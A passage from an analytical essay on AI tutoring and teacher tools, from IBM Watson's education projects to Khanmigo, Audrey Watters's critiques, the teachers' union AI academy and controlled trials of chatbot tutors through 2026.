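Nitta and DiCerbo both have a stake in their explanations. Nitta later co-founded Merlyn Mind, which sells AI assistants for teachers, and DiCerbo joined Khan Academy, a nonprofit that now offers a chatbot tutor. Still, their views partly overlap. DiCerbo does not regard the chatbot as a replacement for a human tutor, and Nitta accepts that such programs may be useful "homework helpers".

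Toppo writes that the project was "essentially dead" by 2017. But on 1 November of that year, EDUCAUSE's *See What Pearson and IBM Watson Are Cooking Up in the Labs* invited colleges to see the tutor's "incredible progress". Fast Company Middle East's *Years before ChatGPT, one of the creators of IBM’s Watson tried to* mentions a 2018 pilot in Pearson's psychology courseware, and the three commercial titles were in use that fall.

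Probably only Nitta's plan for a general tutor ended in 2017, and the narrower Pearson product continued. Nitta left IBM around then, so his remark about "little to no discernible impact" may describe earlier trials and should not count as a verdict on the version Pearson sold. No notice of its withdrawal has turned up. By late 2023 Pearson was testing new AI study tools for its electronic textbooks. IBM declined to discuss its work in education with Toppo.

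### Teacher Advisor

Teacher Advisor opened to all teachers on 13 September 2017, more than eight months after Litow's target of the end of 2016. It covered mathematics from kindergarten to fifth grade. Will (2017), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Find the Right Lesson Plans?*, explains that a teacher typed in a topic, such as equivalent fractions, and chose a grade. The tool recommended a lesson, partly based on what other teachers had searched for and used, and listed alternatives. It also listed the learning goals and prerequisite skills, as IBM had promised. If only part of a 17-minute video was relevant, the tool could start it there.

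The first version of Teacher Advisor had more than 1,000 lessons, teaching strategies and videos, according to Bolkan's *IBM Rolls Out Free AI Tool for Math Teachers*. They came from established sources such as EngageNY and the teachers' union's own lesson-sharing site. IBM delivered more than the hundreds of vetted lessons it had promised, and it kept the tool free. But Litow had also talked of making Watson "the teacher coach", and Teacher Advisor did not watch a teacher's lessons or look at students' work to suggest changes, as a coach would. It was a specialized search engine for good material, and teachers had to work out for themselves what their students needed.

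The tool could still be very useful. Ainsworth and Olivo, two teachers who had tested it, praised it warmly in *Quality Teaching Needs Quality Support*. Ainsworth had moved from kindergarten to fourth and fifth grade and used it to learn the mathematics standards for those grades. She said it cut hours of searching to minutes. Olivo's fifth-graders ranged from first-grade to eighth-grade level, and she used it to trace which earlier skills a student might be missing. Both teachers belonged to the union that had helped develop the tool, and neither reported test results.

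The IBM Foundation (2018) announced the following August that over 12,000 elementary school teachers had "embraced" Teacher Advisor in less than a year. It didn't say whether that meant using the tool every week or trying it once. The Foundation said in the same press release that the United States had over 1.8 million public elementary school teachers, so the tool had reached at most about one in 150. Its collection had grown to more than 8,000 resources, with the addition of middle school mathematics and help for students with learning and attention difficulties. Nearly nine in ten of the instructional coaches who had used it and answered a survey said they would recommend it, but the Foundation didn't say how many answered. These are the sponsor's figures for the first year, and they don't measure whether students learned more mathematics.

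### Watson Element and the Sesame project

Watson Element reached schools on schedule in October 2016. It kept records on students and let teachers share notes with colleagues across a district (Siu, *IBM Watson Launches First Mobile App For Education*, 2016). That article and THE Journal's *IBM Launches New Education App for iPad* (2016) appeared within two weeks of the launch, too early to report any effect on students.

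IBM later combined the app and its companion product, Enlight, into Watson Education Classroom. IBM's *Release Notes* list four updates between 31 July and 24 September 2018 and none after that. The product may have remained available after the last update, and no withdrawal notice has been found.

As for the Sesame agreement, Toppo reports that Sesame Workshop envisioned a voice-activated Elmo doll that would hold short conversations with children, assess their skills and reply in ways that helped them progress. He doesn't say whether anyone built the doll, and Sesame Workshop declined to comment.

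## Watters's argument and the chatbot tutors, 2022 to 2026

In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, predicted that AI would transform education. On 9 April 2026 the news site Chalkbeat published his explanation of why it hadn't done so yet. He told the reporter Matt Barnum that Khanmigo, his organization's chatbot tutor, had been "a non-event" for a lot of students and that "they just didn't use it much." The next day, Watters greeted the article in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* (2026) with what she called "very vocal guffaws".

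After her history of teaching machines came out in 2021, Watters quit Twitter, closed Hack Education and turned to fitness technology, food and exercise, according to the podcast host Neil Selwyn (Selwyn, in *Audrey Watters’ ‘Second Breakfast’*). By late 2024 she had returned to education technology and was writing about Khanmigo.

### A tutor for every student

In his 2023 TED talk, Khan said AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by "giving every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor", as Watters quotes him. He relied on a 1984 paper by Benjamin Bloom, who reported that one-to-one tutoring raised students' results by two standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift a student from the middle of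 the class to above about 98% of it. The eight percentile points that Carnegie Learning's algebra course added in its second year equal about a fifth of one standard deviation. Watters objects that nobody has replicated Bloom's findings. If she is right, even human tutors may not produce the gain Khan promised from software.

The cost of tutoring gave schools a reason to want such software. One West Texas district spent more than $5.6 million on tutoring 6,000 students, according to LA School Report, which is over $930 each.

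Khan explained the low use of Khanmigo by comparing it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help. "Some will; most won't", he said, as quoted on the education blog Who-cester (2026). Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, added that students "aren't great at asking questions well". Mishra (2026), in *Why Sal Khan’t*, quotes her as saying, "So far I am not seeing the revolution in education." DiCerbo had blamed the Watson tutor's failure on the language technology of its time. Khanmigo had much better language technology, but many students still ignored it, which supports Nitta's view that engagement is the harder problem.

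Khan Academy has since built Khanmigo into the problems students are working on, so they no longer have to look for it. Watters describes this as ramming AI "down our throats" and accuses DiCerbo of blaming the students. That reading is ungenerous, because students who don't know what they have misunderstood can't ask about it, and a human tutor would usually speak first. The Watson tutor also asked questions, so Khan Academy has moved toward IBM and Pearson's older design. But Watters has a point about demand, because once the chatbot appears inside every exercise, a rise in use will no longer show that students want it.

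Khan now calls AI "part of the solution". The blog Curmudgucation (2026) contrasts this retreat with his 2024 book on how AI "will revolutionize education". Khan denies giving up. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he writes that he is candid about what is not working yet because helping students requires it.

He also defends Khan Academy's practice exercises, which predate Khanmigo. Citing several studies, he told the newsletter When You Wonder that students who practiced for 30 to 60 minutes a week learned 20% to 40% faster over a year. If their classmates gained 10 points, they would have gained 12 to 14. But students who practice every week may be more diligent to begin with, and a fair test has to separate the effect of the exercises from the effect of diligence. The figures also don't measure Khanmigo's effect.

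### Refusing a product that works

Watters thinks the outcome was predictable. In *The Broken Record*, she writes that there will be no AI tutor revolution, just as there was none from teaching machines, computer-assisted instruction, personalized learning or MOOCs (free online courses open to anyone). She adds in *Broken Record*, a newsletter from May 2026, that promoters have sold the same idea as "intelligent tutoring systems", "adaptive learning", "personalized learning" and now AI tutors. When a defender of Khanmigo said it was still early days, Watters replied in *Stuck Character Service* that researchers had built the first intelligent tutoring system in the late 1960s. She lists Roger Schank, whose attack on IBM she had quoted in 2016, among the early AI researchers who cared about how people learn.

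The months around the Chalkbeat article gave Watters good examples of forgetfulness. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, asked an audience at an education summit whether anyone remembered the MOOC revolution. Nobody on stage reminded him that in 2012 he had predicted a technological "tsunami" in education. Days after Khan's admission, Khan Academy announced a venture with TED and the testing organization ETS to offer a bachelor's degree in AI for as little as $10,000, with no university taking part.

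The repeated failure of predicted revolutions in education is a good reason to doubt the next prediction, but a weaker guide to whether a particular tutor teaches anything. A program could fall far short of Bloom's two standard deviations and still be worth using. The reasons for the earlier failures also matter. *AI Tutors* is a 2024 debate about Khan's book between Bailey and John Warner in the journal Education Next. Warner, the skeptic, cited both Watters's history and IBM's abandoned Watson tutor. But language models can answer the free-form questions that the Watson tutor could not handle, and today's models are far better at it than the GPT-4 on which Khan Academy built Khanmigo. Watson's failure is therefore evidence only about whether students will keep talking to a program, not about what language models can do.

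Watters also underrates the technology in other ways. She wrote in April that no research had found that asking the right kind of questions gets better answers from AI. John Bailey, Warner's opponent and a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, had already described such research in 2024. In one study, researchers gave GPT-4 an expert teacher's analysis of a student's mistake, including the type of error and a strategy for responding. People rated its replies 76% better than those it wrote without the analysis. Watters has a stronger case when she doubts that better questions lead to better learning, which this study did not measure.

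Watters's main argument no longer depends on whether AI works. On 23 November 2026 she spoke in a California State University series whose organizers were petitioning the university to cancel its ChatGPT contract and "Invest in Humans" (California Faculty Association). In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she disagreed with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had gone from calling some AI "snake oil" to calling AI a "normal technology" like electricity. She said that AI did not work as advertised, but that "regardless of whether it 'works' or doesn't, AI remains a major societal problem."

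In 2016, Watters complained that companies vouched for their own products, which independent evidence could have answered. No trial result could answer her 2026 objection to Anthropic's Claude for Teachers. When the product was released that July, another critic asked why it existed. In *Who Is Ed-Tech For?*, Watters (2026) borrowed the late scholar David Golumbia's verdict on ChatGPT, that it should not exist.

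She has several reasons for refusing, most of them rooted in her earlier work. One is that ed-tech, as Watters (2026) argues in *To Dismantle Democracy, You Subvert Public Schools*, has long moved control of education from public institutions to private companies, which end up managing infrastructure, curriculum, assessment and teaching itself. This is close to the warning she quoted from Ben Williamson in 2016. In *The Blackboard Way of Knowledge* (2026), Watters told an audience at Princeton about a professor who thought educators should be critical of AI but needn't worry much about other classroom technology. She disagreed, and gave the learning management system, the software that Blackboard and its competitors sell, as an example of a product that had already made teaching fit its design. In *The Work Ahead* (2026), Watters says her essay "Ed-Tech is Management", from the same week,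 is about outsourcing and "managed services". She also accuses Google of threatening to cut off schools' access to Search to make them use AI.

Another reason is consent, which she had raised about Jill Watson in 2019. In May 2026 she reported that Arizona State University had taken professors' course materials without their knowledge to train a chatbot that would sell short lessons for $5 a month. She made a similar complaint about Claude for Teachers, arguing that by marketing directly to individual teachers, Anthropic bypassed the school districts legally responsible for protecting students' data. She also claimed that the company mainly wanted classroom data for its models, but the article she linked as support was about AI companies buying old books.

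She also objects to what the software is for. Watters (2025), in *I’m Sorry. There’s Been a Misunderstanding*, quotes the mathematician and educator Seymour Papert, who complained in 1980 that schools used computers to put children through exercises, with "the computer programming the child". Her current example is Alpha School, a private school that advertises two hours of academic work a day on software. In *The Broken Record* she asks why speed and efficiency should be a school's goals, and quotes the mathematics teacher Michael Pershan. Pershan allows that Alpha might one day succeed and that its students might do well on tests without ever reading a book, in which case schools might wonder why they taught novels or mathematics at all.

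Pershan makes the best argument for refusing a product that works, because he accepts that the product succeeded and asks what that success was worth. The objections about consent and data are also serious, but a district could meet many of them with a stricter contract. Watters spends less time on what students could lose when a school refuses a product. If a chatbot helped a student who had no other tutor, a school that refused it on principle would deny that student the help.

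### The union's second thoughts, and the districts'

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, which had helped IBM build Teacher Advisor, joined its local affiliate in announcing the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center in New York. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic provided $23 million. Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025) gives the goal as training 400,000 educators in five years, about a tenth of the US teaching workforce. The companies' funding comes to about $58 per educator.

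Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, called the academy the first partnership between a union and technology companies on AI, but the union's partnership on Teacher Advisor was nine years older. The academy was at least the union's third such partnership, since Campus Labor's *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025) lists an earlier agreement with Microsoft, which grew out of a wider one between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions.

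The union helped IBM make Teacher Advisor, a single free tool, whereas the academy teaches people to use a general technology that its three funders sell. Teachers are supposed to help design tools and give developers feedback, but the academy has no single product that an outsider could test, and its target is a number of teachers trained. The companies also stand to gain more than IBM did, because trained teachers are more likely to become customers. Route Fifty raised this doubt in the headline of a 2025 article, *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?*

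The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argued that if educators stayed out, people who "may not share our values or priorities" would make the decisions for them. She compared the union's choice to a GPS, which leaves the driver in charge, rather than a driverless car. In its email to members, the AFT also cited the Trump administration's hostility to public education. Mariely Sanchez, a fourth-grade teacher who spent that summer learning about AI, told Route Fifty that it was "here to stay" and that teachers should learn to use it the right way.

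Watters (2026), in *Present Company Excepted*, calls the claim that a technology is "here to stay" speculation, since people can decide politically to do without it. Two weeks after the academy's launch, in *The Prime Directive*, Watters had wished for just one school that would say no to the AI companies. By October 2026, the New York City and Los Angeles school systems had paused AI in their classrooms, according to EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026). They cited student safety, which leaves room to resume later. Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media, whose researchers had spent months testing chatbots while posing as teenagers, supported the pause and had not yet found a tool she considered valuable for learning. But blocking a tool at school did not always stop students from using it. In her organization's survey, more than half of the teenagers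 whose school had blocked an AI tool switched to using it on a personal device.

### What the trials measured

Watters wrote in July 2026 that the AI industry had little to show beyond "a bunch of anecdotes". This was already untrue of tutoring in 2024, when Bailey summarized several controlled trials in the Education Next debate. Although Bailey is an advocate, he included one with a damaging result.

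In a study of nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, researchers gave some of them GPT-4 for three mathematics sessions covering 15% of the curriculum. Those students did between 48% and 127% better than the others while they had the tool. After researchers took it away, they did 17% worse than the others, apparently because they had used it as a "crutch" instead of learning the skills. Safeguards built into one version largely prevented this harm but did not produce a gain. A company could therefore truthfully advertise the 127% improvement even if students had learned no mathematics from its product.

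Some students in a Harvard physics course used a chatbot that researchers had designed for the purpose, while others attended an active-learning class, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. The chatbot group learned about twice as much, in a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 for the class. Bailey credits careful design, including immediate feedback and letting students set their own pace. He appears to list this trial twice, so he has a little less evidence than it seems. The result is striking, and the active-learning class was a demanding comparison. But these were Harvard students doing an assigned lesson of about an hour, and Khanmigo's problem was that schoolchildren did not use it when they had a choice.

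In Ghana, students used a mathematics tutor called Rori through WhatsApp for an hour a week. Their scores grew by the equivalent of an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per student. Even a fraction of that gain would be good value compared with the Texas district's $930. The result is most useful to a school if the researchers counted every student offered the tutor, including those who gave up. If a tutor adds 10 points for students who use it, but only one in five does, the school's average rises by 2 points. A report on the users alone would make the program look five times as effective as it was.

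In the largest trial in Bailey's summary, human tutors stayed in charge while an AI product, Tutor CoPilot, gave them suggestions as they worked. The randomized trial included 1,800 students. Those whose tutors had the software were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating. The gains are modest, but the students still have a human tutor to keep them working. This fits the view of Dan Meyer, who wrote an obituary for Khanmigo that April (Meyer (2026), in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*) and had argued after the Stanford summit that "it's humans who help humans do hard things".

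These trials contradict the claim that AI tutoring products can't deliver, but none comes close to demonstrating Khan's tutor for every student. The Turkish trial is the only one for which Bailey makes clear that researchers tested students without the tool. Such testing matters more as models improve, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes in its explanations but can also do more of a student's homework correctly. Watters points her readers to newer research titled "AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance", which suggests that the Turkish result was not peculiar to one school or to GPT-4.

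Vendors have moved faster than researchers. EdSurge's *Can Schools Trust AI Features in Edtech Products?* reported in September 2026 that vendors were adding AI features to existing teaching materials and often claiming that the features worked. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews school curricula, looked for the evidence, and EdSurge thought its findings raised "hard questions" for districts about to buy. Some of these features let a teacher check the material first, while others show it directly to students. If a vendor cited the Harvard trial to support its own chatbot, a district would have to assume that a different program would work as well with younger students who were free to ignore it.
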